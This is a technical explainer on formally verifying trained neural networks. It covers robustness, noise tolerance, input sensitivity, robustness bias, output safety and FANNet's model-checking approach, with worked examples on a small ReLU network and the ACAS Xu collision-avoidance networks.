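# Formal verification of trained neural networks beyond adversarial robustness: noise tolerance, sensitivity, bias, reachability and temporal properties

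## What does it mean to verify a trained network?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. It is best known for its use on ordinary computer programs, but researchers now also apply it to neural networks, which are functions that a training algorithm produces from examples. People use these networks to classify images, support medical diagnosis and, in some prototypes, steer aircraft. Most verification research on networks is about whether a small change to one input can change the network's output. Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023), in *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation*, also examine how much noise a network tolerates, which inputs it is sensitive to, and whether noise harms one output class more than another. Other researchers study the full range of outputs a network can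 produce, or its behaviour over time inside a larger machine. The same few definitions apply to all of these properties.

### A network as a fixed function

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector x by a weight matrix A, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function f. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) therefore treats a layer as the function x ↦ f(Ax + b) and a network as the composition of its layers. In a ReLU network, the activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output layer usually has no activation function. Training adjusts the weights and biases. Once training stops, they are constants, so the same input always gives the same output and verification can begin.

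ReLU networks are well suited to proof because each unit is either active and passes its value on unchanged, or inactive and outputs zero. When the state of every unit is fixed, the network computes a single linear formula, so the network as a whole is piecewise linear. Bollig shows that an algorithm can decide whether any statement about such a network is true if the statement uses only linear arithmetic and logical connectives, though the algorithm may be far too slow to use.

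A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − 4)

The network assigns class A if h1 exceeds h2 and class B otherwise, so a tie goes to B. The input (10, 6) gives h1 = 4 and h2 = 2, hence class A. The input (10, 8) gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 4, hence class B. These two points will be the seed inputs, the concrete inputs to which an analyst applies noise. Wherever both units are active, as they are at both seeds, the network assigns class A exactly when the linear expression x1 − 2·x2 + 4 is greater than zero.

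### Specifications, and why tests cannot establish them

Before proving that a network is correct, someone has to say what correct means, and for a trained network this is awkward. Bollig gives the example of an animal classifier. It ought to recognise a dog as a dog, but nobody can write down a formula for which grids of pixels show dogs, and with such a formula in hand there would be little reason to train a network. What people can write down are partial requirements. A specification joins a condition P on the inputs to a condition Q on the outputs:

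for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds.

According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), verifiers typically work with properties of this form, where P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition.

Local robustness is the best-known instance. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same class to every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ. Here P means "within δ of x" and Q means "same class as x". The definition avoids the dog problem by using the network's own answer at x as the standard. If the network misclassifies x, a proof of local robustness therefore guarantees the same wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood.

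For the small network's first seed, (10, 6), with δ = 0.5, x1 lies between 9.5 and 10.5 and x2 between 5.5 and 6.5, so h1 lies between 3 and 5 and h2 between 1.5 and 2.5. The smallest possible h1 exceeds the largest possible h2, so the network assigns every input in the square to class A. These few lines of arithmetic are a complete proof covering infinitely many inputs.

Enlarging the square to δ = 0.7 breaks local robustness, because the input (9.3, 6.7) gives h1 = 2.6 and h2 = 2.7, which is class B. The failing inputs fill a small triangle in one corner, about one part in 784 of the square's area. A tester who drew a hundred inputs at random from the square would see no failure about 88 times in 100. Testing the four corners would expose this fault, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so its neighbourhood has 2^3072 corners. In a larger network, the fault also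 may not be at a corner.

So no practical number of passing tests can prove that a network meets a specification, though a single failing test can refute it. The same limit applies to deliberate attacks. Naseer and colleagues point out that gradient-based searches for harmful noise can show that a network is fragile, but guarantee nothing when they find no such noise.

### What a verifier's answer means

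A verifier usually searches for a violation, which is an input that satisfies P but whose output breaks Q. SAT, short for satisfiable, means that such an input exists, so the specification fails, and the verifier returns the input as a counterexample. UNSAT means that no such input exists in the model under study, so the specification holds. In the small network, the query "is there an input within 0.7 of (10, 6) in class B?" is SAT, with (9.3, 6.7) as a counterexample. If 0.7 is reduced to 0.5, the query is UNSAT.

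A sound verifier never declares a false property true; *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires that its counterexamples be genuine. A complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample in finite time. The interval arithmetic above is sound but not complete. For example, it cannot prove a second specification for the same square (δ = 0.5), that h1 + h2 never exceeds 7, because adding the upper ends of the two ranges gives 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. The specification is true, since both units are active throughout the square and their sum is x1 − 4, which never exceeds 6.5. The interval bound is too loose because it uses a low value of x2 to maximize h1 and a high value to maximize h2. With only this bound, a sound verifier must return "unknown". Splitting the square at x2 = 6 is enough to prove the specification, because the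 bound becomes 5 + 2 = 7 in the lower half and 4.5 + 2.5 = 7 in the upper half.

The main families of solver differ in how they handle the two states of each ReLU. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines logical case analysis with a solver for linear inequalities. Reluplex, an SMT solver by Katz and colleagues, repairs violated ReLU constraints one by one and splits a unit into its two cases only when repairs keep failing. Mixed-integer programming represents each unit's state with a 0-or-1 variable and passes the resulting inequalities to an optimiser. Bound propagation computes ranges of possible values layer by layer, usually using linear bounds that are tighter than plain intervals, and branch and bound splits the problem wherever those bounds are too loose. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP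 2026)* that combining these last two methods on graphics processors gave the best results in the field's annual contest.

A sound proof about a network may not hold for the code that runs it, because most verifiers reason about real numbers while a deployed network computes with rounded ones. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), which never decreases over the real numbers but can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic. There, the input 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994.

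Solvers also make rounding errors. Katz and colleagues proved their method sound but implemented it in floating-point arithmetic for speed, and they state that the implementation's checks on accumulated error do not guarantee soundness. Solvers can also have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, and the organisers counted one of its answers as incorrect. NeuralSAT solved 2,637, and they counted 94 of its answers as incorrect, including some with a missing counterexample. A SAT answer is easier to trust than an UNSAT one, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample and check the output. The result of this check is harder to judge near a class boundary. Ladner and colleagues let a counterexample's output miss the requirement by up to 0.0001 without penalty, but did not count such a near miss as disproving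 another tool's proof.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of the field tests its tools on one family of networks, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains that the system's designers scored the possible manoeuvres in a grid of discrete situations and stored the scores in a table of hundreds of gigabytes. They then reduced the table by a factor of 180, to about 120 million situations and more than 2 gigabytes, which was still too large for certified avionics. A neural network can approximate the same table in a few megabytes.

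Seven quantities describe an encounter. Five are inputs to the network: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The other two are the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which engineers divided into nine values. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs, with 13,305 weights and biases in total. The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

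The designers of the older, table-based approach tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that that many simulations cannot rule out faults in a continuous network, and they wrote ten specifications to check with Reluplex. Competitions still check the first four specifications on all 45 networks.

| Property | If the encounter is like this | then the network must do this | Reluplex result, 2017 |
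|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and much slower (at most 60 feet per second against at least 1,145) | Keep the score for "clear of conflict" at or below 1,500 | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Never give "clear of conflict" the highest score, which would make it the worst choice | Proved on 1 network, violated on 35 |
| 3 | The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead, and approaching fast | Never advise "clear of conflict" | Proved on all 42 networks tested |
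| 4 | The intruder is at the same distance and angle, but flying away more slowly than the aircraft behind it | Never advise "clear of conflict" | Proved on all 42 networks tested |

None of the four is a robustness property, because none has a seed input or a reference answer to preserve. Property 1 covers every angle and heading, and it bounds the value of a score regardless of which advisory is selected. A network could be locally robust around thousands of recorded encounters and still violate property 3 at an input between them. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five arbitrary points on one network. At one point they found a counterexample for δ = 0.05 and proved that none exists for δ = 0.025. At another they proved the network robust for δ = 0.1, but that proof took 14,560 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for δ = 0.01.

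Katz and colleagues judged the failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may be advised to keep turning even when the intruder is far off. The specification was stricter than necessary. For property 8, which concerns a single network, the fault lay in the network. The counterexample confirmed a discrepancy with the original table that was already suspected from simulations, and the remedy was to retrain. A counterexample shows only that a network and a specification disagree, so people who know the application have to decide which one to correct.

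Tools have improved a great deal since then. Reluplex took about 110 hours in total for its 41 proofs of property 1. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 instances, covering the first four properties on all 45 networks and six other properties on one network each. Three tools solved every instance, and found that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47.

The weaker entries show what soundness and completeness mean in practice. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, tries an attack, then bound propagation without splitting, and otherwise answers "unknown". It settled 92 of the 186. SobolBox settled 157 without error, but it estimates the range of each output from samples and optimisation. Its 115 verdicts of "holds" are therefore well-founded guesses, and its developer describes such verdicts as unsound. Two of its answers were wrong on a different benchmark, of image-generating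 networks.

Even a full set of proofs for the 45 networks would not show that two aircraft stay apart. Each specification covers a single advisory at a single moment, but whether the aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories, with the aircraft moving and the system switching networks between them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examines this whole loop and concludes that the compressed system is unsafe.

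## Which properties go beyond robustness, and how do they differ from it?

Local robustness is a yes-or-no property of a network at one seed input under one noise bound. In *FANNet*, Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) set out to analyse "properties beyond network robustness" and named three: noise tolerance, input-node sensitivity and training bias, which later papers call robustness bias. In 2023, Naseer and colleagues added output safety, which requires the outputs to stay within a permitted range. How far each of the four goes beyond robustness depends on its exact definition, which changed from paper to paper.

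A robustness query makes a convenient yardstick. Let R(x, r) stand for this statement about a seed x and a noise bound r:

R(x, r): for every noise vector η within the bound r, F(x + η) = F(x),

where F(x) is the class that the network assigns to x. If a finite number of such queries settles a property, the property needs no new kind of verification, although it may still tell an engineer something that a single query does not.

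| Property | What it quantifies over | Form of the answer | What robustness queries can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | All noise within one bound, at one seed | Yes or no | All of it, with one query |
| Noise tolerance | All noise within successive bounds, at every seed in a set | A number | All of it, to any chosen precision |
| Input-node sensitivity, other inputs fixed | All noise on one input, at one seed | Yes or no, or a number for each direction | All of it, with the noise confined to that input |
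| Input-node sensitivity, other inputs noisy | All pairs of noisy inputs that differ in one feature only | Yes or no | Only the case in which the network is robust at that bound |
| Robustness bias | All noise, at the seeds of two or more classes | A comparison | A comparison of tolerances, but not a count of harmful noise patterns |
| Output safety | All inputs in a region, with no seed | Yes or no | Nothing in general, though the same verifiers can check it |

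### How to measure noise

"Within the bound r" means nothing until someone chooses a measure of size. Most certification work uses an Lp norm:

‖η‖p = (|η1|^p + … + |ηn|^p)^(1/p).

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the inputs, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, so an L∞ bound of r lets every input move by up to r at once. This norm defines the squares of δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.7 around the first seed, and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses it to define local robustness.

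Naseer (2024), in *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks*, objects that researchers usually add such noise to normalised inputs, which software has already rescaled to a common range such as 0 to 1. Real noise mostly enters earlier, in the raw measurements. Naseer therefore prefers relative noise, which is proportional to each raw value. With a bound of N per cent, the noise on input i must satisfy

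|ηi| ≤ (N/100) · |xi|.

At 10%, the seed (10, 6) can move by 1 in x1 and by 0.6 in x2. This region is a box whose sides generally differ in length, although the 2023 paper describes it as an L∞ ball. The distinction matters little to a solver, because *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) encodes robustness over any region that is a union of polyhedra, and a box is one of the simplest polyhedra.

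Relative noise suits a sensor whose error grows with its reading. It suits a sensor with a constant error less well, and it adds no noise to an input of zero. The amount of noise also depends on where the scale places zero. For example, 10% of 20 degrees Celsius is 2 degrees, but 10% of the same temperature in kelvins is about 29.

The choice of measure can change a conclusion, as the small two-input network shows. Near both seeds, the network's score is x1 − 2·x2 + 4, and a positive score means class A. The score is 2 at the first seed, (10, 6), and −2 at the second, (10, 8), so both have the same margin. Relative noise of a fraction r in each input can lower the first seed's score by at most 10r + 2·6r = 22r, so class A survives whenever r is below 1/11. It can raise the second seed's score by at most 10r + 2·8r = 26r, so class B survives whenever r is below 1/13. Rounded down to whole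 percentages, the first seed tolerates 9% noise and the second 7%.

| Noise measure | Limit for the first seed, (10, 6) | Limit for the second seed, (10, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| L∞ | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Relative | 9.1% | 7.7% |

Only relative noise separates the two seeds, because the second has a larger x2, so the same percentage is a larger change.

### Noise tolerance

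In 2019, Naseer and colleagues defined noise tolerance as the maximum noise Δx_max that leaves the output equal to the true label. Their formula checks only the noisy input x + Δx_max. A network can misclassify an input under a small amount of noise and classify it correctly under a larger amount, so this check does not rule out errors below Δx_max. The 2023 definition rules them out by covering all noise η up to Δx_max.

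It leaves another problem, because it applies to an "arbitrary input" from the whole input domain. Any ReLU network that uses more than one class on a connected domain has inputs as close as one likes to a class boundary, and there the tolerance shrinks to zero. The experiments avoid this by using only correctly classified inputs from the test set. A definition that matches what they do has two steps:

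T(x) = the largest r for which R(x, r) holds,

T(S) = the smallest T(x) among the seeds x in a set S.

A largest r does not always exist. The first seed keeps its class at every r below 1/11, but at exactly 1/11 the worst case is a tie, which goes to B. In such cases, T(x) is the limiting value of r, here 1/11.

A proof for one bound covers every smaller bound, so an analyst can find T(x) by trying different values of r. FANNet starts with a large bound and reduces it until no counterexample remains, although binary search would usually need fewer steps. For the first seed, the verdict is UNSAT at 9% and SAT at 10%, so the tolerance is 9% in whole percentages. Naseer and colleagues call noise tolerance "a stronger property" than robustness, but it adds only the counterexample just above Δx_max, because robustness at Δx_max already implies robustness at every smaller bound.

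Naseer and colleagues wrote, fairly, that existing frameworks were "seldom" used to find a network's noise tolerance, but at least two groups had computed closely related quantities by 2017.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured a network's tolerance by searching for the nearest input that it assigns to a chosen wrong class. They first ran a conventional attack, which gave an upper bound on the distance. They then called Reluplex repeatedly, halving the gap between the smallest distance known to be harmful and the largest proved harmless, until the gap was below 0.001. Their network had fewer than 100 hidden units and classified handwritten digits. Ten images with nine wrong digits each gave 90 searches, of which 38 finished in time under the L∞ norm. In those 38, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged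 0.038. Attacks therefore overstate a network's tolerance. The average difference here was modest, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's distance.

Carlini and colleagues then repeated the searches on a network that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacked images). In the 35 searches that finished on both networks, the average minimum distance rose 4.2-fold, from 0.039 to 0.165. A robustness check at one fixed radius could have shown that this training helped, but not by how much.

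*Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) defines a measure for a whole class m, without using seeds. In its simplest form, the measure is the largest Φ such that, for every input at which the probability of m is at least α times that of any other class, noise with an L1 norm below Φ leaves m the most probable class. The factor α must exceed 1, because otherwise inputs on the boundary would again make Φ zero. A looser version requires only that m stay among the k most probable classes, and the experiments use k = 2. Cheng and colleagues compute Φ directly by solving a mixed-integer optimisation problem.

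The small network also has a maximum resilience if a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities, follows h1 and h2. Setting α to e², about 7.4, selects the inputs at which one unit exceeds the other by at least 2. One unit of L1 noise can change the difference between h1 and h2 by at most 2, and moving x2 from 6 to 7 at the first seed changes it by 2. So Φ = 1 for class A, and the same argument from the second seed gives Φ = 1 for class B. Each Φ covers infinitely many inputs, while T(S) covers only the seeds in S, so in this respect the older measure goes further beyond local robustness than FANNet does. But Φ must also hold for inputs that no real device would produce, and the worst of these may determine its value.

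Certification papers often give bounds on the tolerance rather than its exact value, because the exact value takes too long to compute. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) notes that methods guaranteed to find the minimum distortion worked only on very small networks, and that a single input could take hours on a network with 300 hidden units. A sound but incomplete verifier gives a lower bound on T(x), and a successful attack gives an upper bound. A certificate at a fixed radius is one such lower bound, since it proves only that the tolerance is at least that large.

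### Input-node sensitivity

The 2019 definition changes one input and keeps the others at their original values. Input a is insensitive to the noise if

F(x with xa replaced by xa + ηa) = F(x).

Naseer's 2024 definition has the same form. Checking it for all noise values ηa within a bound is an ordinary robustness query with the noise bound on every other input set to zero.

In *Verification of the learned model*, part of the University of York's guidance on assuring machine learning, Grese and Pasareanu define sensitivity as the smallest change to a single feature that alters the network's prediction. A verifier such as Marabou can find that change and prove that no smaller one would alter the prediction. In an asymmetric version of the test, the analyst uses separate bounds for decreases and increases.

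At the first seed, noise on x1 alone changes the class only when it lowers x1 by at least 20%, from 10 to 8, while any increase favours class A. Noise on x2 alone changes the class only when it raises x2 by at least 16.7%, from 6 to 7. The network is therefore twice as sensitive to x2 as to x1 in absolute terms, but almost equally sensitive to both in relative terms. A ranking of inputs by sensitivity thus also depends on whether noise is measured in absolute or relative terms. Grese and Pasareanu add that the asymmetric test can identify "biases in the network". These differ from a bias between output classes, because the test compares positive and negative noise on a single feature.

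In 2023, Naseer and colleagues added a remark that changes the meaning of insensitivity. An input now counts as insensitive whatever noise the other inputs receive within the bound. This matters because noise on two inputs together can change the class even when noise on either one alone cannot. At a 10% bound, noise on x1 alone or x2 alone never changes the first seed's class. With the worst noise on both, the input becomes (9, 6.6), which gives h1 = 2.4 and h2 = 2.6, and the class changes to B. Both inputs are therefore insensitive at 10% by the 2019 definition, even though the network is not robust at that bound.

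The remark itself allows two interpretations. If it means that the noisy input must always keep the seed's original class, then every input gets the same verdict, because the condition is simply R(x, r). Even an input that the network ignores entirely would count as sensitive whenever the others could cause an error. A more useful version compares pairs:

input a is sensitive within the bound r if two noisy versions of x, both within r, differ only in input a and receive different classes.

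By this definition x1 is sensitive at 10%, since (10, 6.6) belongs to class A and (9, 6.6) to class B. So is x2, since (9, 6) belongs to A. When R(x, r) holds, no feature is sensitive. The converse is also true, because any noisy input can be reached by changing the features one at a time, and if no single change alters the class, the class stays the same throughout. Above the noise tolerance, at least one feature must be sensitive, but the failure of R(x, r) does not show which one. Sensitivity goes beyond robustness because the verifier has to compare two runs of the network, as it also does for many definitions of fairness and monotonicity.

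Instead of running this two-copy check, FANNet collects noise vectors that cause misclassification and looks for patterns in them, such as an input whose noise is never positive. Naseer and colleagues state that they do not aim to find every counterexample, so a sign may be missing only because the search stopped early. A sign that does occur can also mislead. At a 20% bound, raising x1 by 2% and x2 by 20% takes the first seed to (10.2, 7.2), with h1 = 3 and h2 = 3.2, so the network assigns class B. The list now contains positive noise on x1, even though raising x1 favoured the correct class. To prove that no counterexample has positive noise on a given input, an analyst can run one more query that restricts that input's noise to positive values and leaves the others free. If the verdict is UNSAT, the claim holds for that seed and bound.

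### Robustness bias

Under the 2019 formula for training bias, a network is biased if a noise vector, applied to two inputs from different classes, changes the class of the first but not the second. This condition is too easy to satisfy. If x1 rises by 10% and x2 falls by 10%, the second seed becomes (11, 7.2) and the network misclassifies it as A, while the first seed stays in A. If x1 falls and x2 rises by the same percentage, the first seed switches to B and the second stays in B. By this definition, the small network is biased towards both A and B.

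Naseer and colleagues fixed this in 2023 by requiring the asymmetry "for a significantly large number of noise patterns". They gave no threshold, and with real-valued noise the number of patterns is infinite. If noise is limited to whole percentages, the number is finite, and a 10% bound allows 21 values for each of the two inputs, or 441 noise vectors. Of these, 16 cause an error only at the second seed, 4 cause an error only at the first, and the other 421 cause no error at either. One could call 16 against 4 a strong bias towards A, or call 16 out of 441 negligible. Choosing between these readings requires a threshold and a denominator.

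Naseer offered a stricter version in 2024. A network is biased if no noise within the bound changes the class of any correctly classified input from one class, while all noise within the bound changes the class of every such input from another. Taken at its word, this rules out every network, because the bound includes zero noise, which changes nothing. Replacing the second "all" and "every" with "some" gives a definition that a verifier can decide:

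R(x, r) holds for every seed x of class A and fails for at least one seed of class B.

At 8%, the small network is biased towards A in this sense. At 7% both seeds are robust and at 10% neither is, so the bias appears only between the two tolerances. Reporting each class's tolerance is clearer than reporting the bias.

Even then, a class's tolerance is that of its weakest seed, so a single odd example can determine it. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) instead uses the whole distribution, plotting for each class the proportion of examples whose distance to the nearest decision boundary exceeds τ as τ increases. In the paper's illustration, the network is about equally accurate on three classes, but one class lies much closer to a boundary and its curve falls faster, which accuracy alone would not reveal. A complete verifier can compute each point on a curve by counting successful robustness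 queries. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) approximates the distances with adversarial attacks and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input. The resulting curves are estimates, so a difference between them does not prove bias.

None of these definitions identifies a cause. Naseer and colleagues say that a biased network often results from an imbalanced dataset, in which one class supplies most of the training examples. That is plausible, but the small network has hand-picked weights and no training, and it still tolerates 9% noise at one seed and 7% at the other. The difference comes from the size of x2 and vanishes under any of the three Lp norms. An analyst who finds a class bias with relative noise should therefore check whether the classes differ in the typical size of their inputs, and whether the bias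 persists under absolute noise, before blaming the training data. Retraining on a balanced dataset would be a more direct test.

Naseer also combines this property with sensitivity in "node robustness bias", where noise affects one input at a time. The network is unbiased at that input if a correct classification is equally likely for every class. Checking this requires probabilities, which a SAT or UNSAT verdict does not provide.

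### Output safety

The 2019 paper has no counterpart to output safety. The 2023 definition takes a box of valid inputs and a box of safe outputs, and requires that

for every x in the valid input box, F(x) lies in the safe output box.

Here F(x) is the network's raw output values. Naseer and colleagues remove the final step that picks the largest value, since a class label has no numerical range to check. The first ACAS Xu property, which limits the score for "clear of conflict", has this form.

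Output safety can hold where robustness fails. Suppose x1 ranges from 9 to 11, x2 ranges from 5 to 7, and the specification requires h1 + h2 to be at most 7. As in the smaller square with δ = 0.5, h1 + h2 equals x1 − 4, which is at most 7 because x1 is at most 11. The specification therefore holds, although the square contains inputs of both classes, such as (10, 6) and (9, 7).

A verifier that handles a general form of output condition can check both properties, though, because local robustness is a special case of that form. Ren and colleagues write the condition as g(N(x)) > 0, where N(x) is the vector of raw outputs and g is a function the user chooses. For local robustness, g is the score of the seed's class minus the highest score among the other classes. For a safety limit, g can be the limit minus the output it applies to. Grese and Pasareanu describe an intermediate case, targeted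 robustness, in which the network may change its answer but not to one particular class. If a network predicts whether a driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast, the designer might tolerate a shift from fast to medium but demand a proof that no small input change turns fast into slow.

### What the international standard counts as robustness

Whether these properties lie beyond robustness depends partly on how the word "robustness" is used, and the international standard 24029-2 uses it more broadly than Naseer and colleagues do. ISO/IEC (2023) list four properties under robustness assessment: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. They add that the list is not exhaustive.

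Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same while the inputs vary over a domain. The standard allows a closed form, in which the variation must stay under a threshold, and an open-ended form, in which the goal is to find the largest stable domain. The closed form corresponds to a robustness query and the open-ended form to noise tolerance, so the standard treats noise tolerance as part of robustness.

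The standard and the research papers use "sensitivity" differently. In the standard, it means how much the output varies when the inputs change. It is usually checked against a threshold and best suits networks that predict a quantity. The papers' input-node sensitivity is closer to what the standard calls relevance, which ranks the inputs by their individual effect on each output. An engineer might use relevance to check that a vehicle classifier relies most on the pixels showing the wheels. The standard warns that experts may disagree about whether a ranking is acceptable, since two networks can have very different rankings and both be satisfactory. It recommends agreeing in advance on how to resolve such disagreements, for example by a vote.

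The meaning of "reachability" also varies. Naseer and colleagues use the term for the outputs a network can produce from its valid inputs, and treat output safety as a case of it. In the standard, a reachability property concerns the states a system can reach over many steps while the network controls it, so verifying it requires a model of both the network and its surroundings. For example, a collision-avoidance network must never steer an aircraft into a collision.

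None of the standard's four properties compares output classes, so robustness bias is the only property in Naseer and colleagues' papers with no direct equivalent in the standard. They have also changed its definition more than that of any other property.

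## How does a model checker analyse a feed-forward network?

FANNet finds a network's noise tolerance with a model checker, a program that engineers mostly use on circuits, communication protocols and control software. Those systems change over time, and the questions about them concern order and time, such as whether every request eventually gets an answer. A feed-forward network receives an input, produces an output and stops, so Naseer and colleagues had to describe it as a system that takes steps before they could use a model checker on it.

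### Kripke structures and temporal logic

A model checker needs a model of the system and a formula, and it searches the model for behaviour that violates the formula. The model is usually a Kripke structure, which Naseer and colleagues define by four parts:

- S, the set of states the system can be in;
- I, the states in which it can start;
- δ, the transitions, which say which state can follow which;
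- L, a labelling that lists the basic statements true in each state.

A path is a sequence of states in which a transition leads from each state to the next.

For example, a simple control unit for a pedestrian crossing has three states, "idle", "requested" and "walk". It starts in idle and stays there until someone presses the button, which moves it to requested. From requested it can stay or move to walk, and from walk it returns to idle.

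Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. X p means that p holds in the next state, G p that p holds in every state from now on, and F p that p holds now or in some later state. A designer might require G(requested → X walk), which means that a walk signal follows every request at the next step. The crossing violates this formula, and the checker returns the path idle, requested, requested as a counterexample. The weaker formula G(requested → F walk) also fails, but no finite path can show this because the walk signal might still come. The checker instead returns a loop, which represents an infinite path that stays in requested forever.

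*Model checking deep neural networks* (Sbai, 2025) classifies search methods by how they handle states. An explicit checker visits states one by one. This soon becomes impossible because each additional binary variable doubles the number of combinations, and thirty variables give more than a billion. A symbolic checker works on whole sets of states at once, representing each set as a formula or a binary decision diagram, which is a graph that tests one binary variable at each node.

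Bounded model checking instead limits the length of the paths. The checker encodes k steps of the system as one formula, which is satisfiable exactly when some path of that length violates the property, and passes it to a solver. If the solver returns SAT, it also returns the violating path. UNSAT rules out violations only within k steps, so the checker increases k and tries again. Some systems have a known completeness threshold, a value of k at which UNSAT proves the property for paths of every length.

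### FANNet step by step

In 2019, Naseer and colleagues chose the model checker nuXmv, which supports integers and real numbers as well as Boolean variables. It can use an SMT solver, which they expected to handle more variables than decision diagrams would.

The first step is to translate the weights, biases and activation functions into SMV, the input language of nuXmv, and the requirements into temporal formulas. For the small two-input network, the translation would take a few lines, which declare a noise variable for each input and define h1, h2 and the class. The formula depends only on the class, so the model goes directly from the input to the output, without separate states for the hidden layers.

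Before adding noise, they compare the model's answers on the test inputs with the true labels. A mismatch can come from an error in the translation or from an input that the original network misclassifies. Their leukaemia network, for example, misclassifies 2 of its 34 test samples, which leaves 32 as seeds. Comparing the model's answers with the original network's would separate the two causes. With either comparison, agreement on a few dozen inputs tests the translation but does not prove it correct.

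The next step is to set a large noise bound and let the noise on each input be any whole percentage within it. The choice is nondeterministic rather than random, so the checker has to account for every possible value. The model adds the noise to the raw input, normalises the result with the mean and standard deviation of the training data, and computes the layers.

The checker then looks for a wrong class. Naseer writes the requirement as

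G X (class = true label),

where X skips the initial state, which has no class yet. If some noise vector leads to a wrong class, nuXmv returns the path, and the noise vector with it. Naseer and colleagues then lower the bound and repeat the search until nuXmv finds no counterexample, which for the small network's first seed, (10, 6), happens at 9%.

A single counterexample is enough to reject a bound, but the analysis of sensitivity and bias needs many. nuXmv might return the same one again, so Naseer and colleagues exclude each noise vector once they have it. With e as the list of vectors found so far, the formula becomes

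G X (class = true label, or noise is in e).

At a 10% bound, the first seed has exactly four counterexamples. As percentage changes in x1 and x2, they are (−10, +9), (−10, +10), (−9, +10) and (−8, +10). The first four searches each return a different one, and the fifth returns UNSAT, which proves the list is complete. On larger networks, a time limit usually stops the searches before one returns UNSAT.

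Naseer also describes a shortcut. When nuXmv finds a harmful vector at one seed, the procedure tests it on the remaining seeds and adds it to their exclusion lists. A later search can then end with "no counterexample" at a seed even though an excluded vector harms it. The tolerance of the whole set is still correct, because that vector has already ruled out the bound. But the counts for individual seeds and classes are correct only if the tests on the remaining seeds record every such case.

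### The size of the explicit model

FANNet has one state for each pairing of a noise combination with an output class. With n noise combinations and C classes, there are nC output states and one initial state, for a total of 1 + nC. Naseer and colleagues allow a transition from every state to every output state, which gives nC(nC + 1) transitions.

With noise of up to 9% in whole percentages, each input to the small network can take 19 values. So n is 19² = 361, and the model has 723 states and 522,006 transitions. Half of the output states can never occur, because the network assigns only one class to each noisy input. Proving 9% tolerance at the first seed means showing that no path reaches any of the 361 states labelled B.

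The number of states grows exponentially with the number of noisy inputs. Naseer gives figures for a heart-disease classifier with two classes and 622 parameters, in which noise affects four inputs:

| Noise bound | Noise combinations | States | Transitions | Average time with FANNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3⁴ = 81 | 163 | 26,406 | 430 seconds |
| 2% | 5⁴ = 625 | 1,251 | about 1.6 million | 13,770 seconds |
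| 10% | 21⁴ = 194,481 | 388,963 | about 151 billion | 87,800 seconds |

The last run took more than 24 hours. Yet when noise is limited to whole percentages, running the network on every noise vector is also a proof. For this classifier, that means 194,481 runs of about 600 multiplications each, which would take an ordinary processor roughly a second.

Naseer compared FANNet with exhaustive testing on the leukaemia network, for noise bounds between 1% and 7%. Testing was much faster at every bound, but its time and memory grew more steeply as the bound increased, and Naseer concludes that model checking has the advantage on larger networks. The experiment offers little support for this, because it varied the noise and kept the network the same. Memory grew steeply because the test program built a table of all noise combinations before it started testing. A program that generated them one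 at a time would need almost no memory.

### From 388,963 states to three

FANNet+, the 2023 version, adds a symbol for the noise to each input instead of listing the noise combinations, and it merges all output states with the same class. For C classes, this leaves 1 + C states and C(C + 1) transitions. A robustness check needs only the labels "correct" and "misclassified", however many classes there are, so the model has three states and six transitions at any noise bound.

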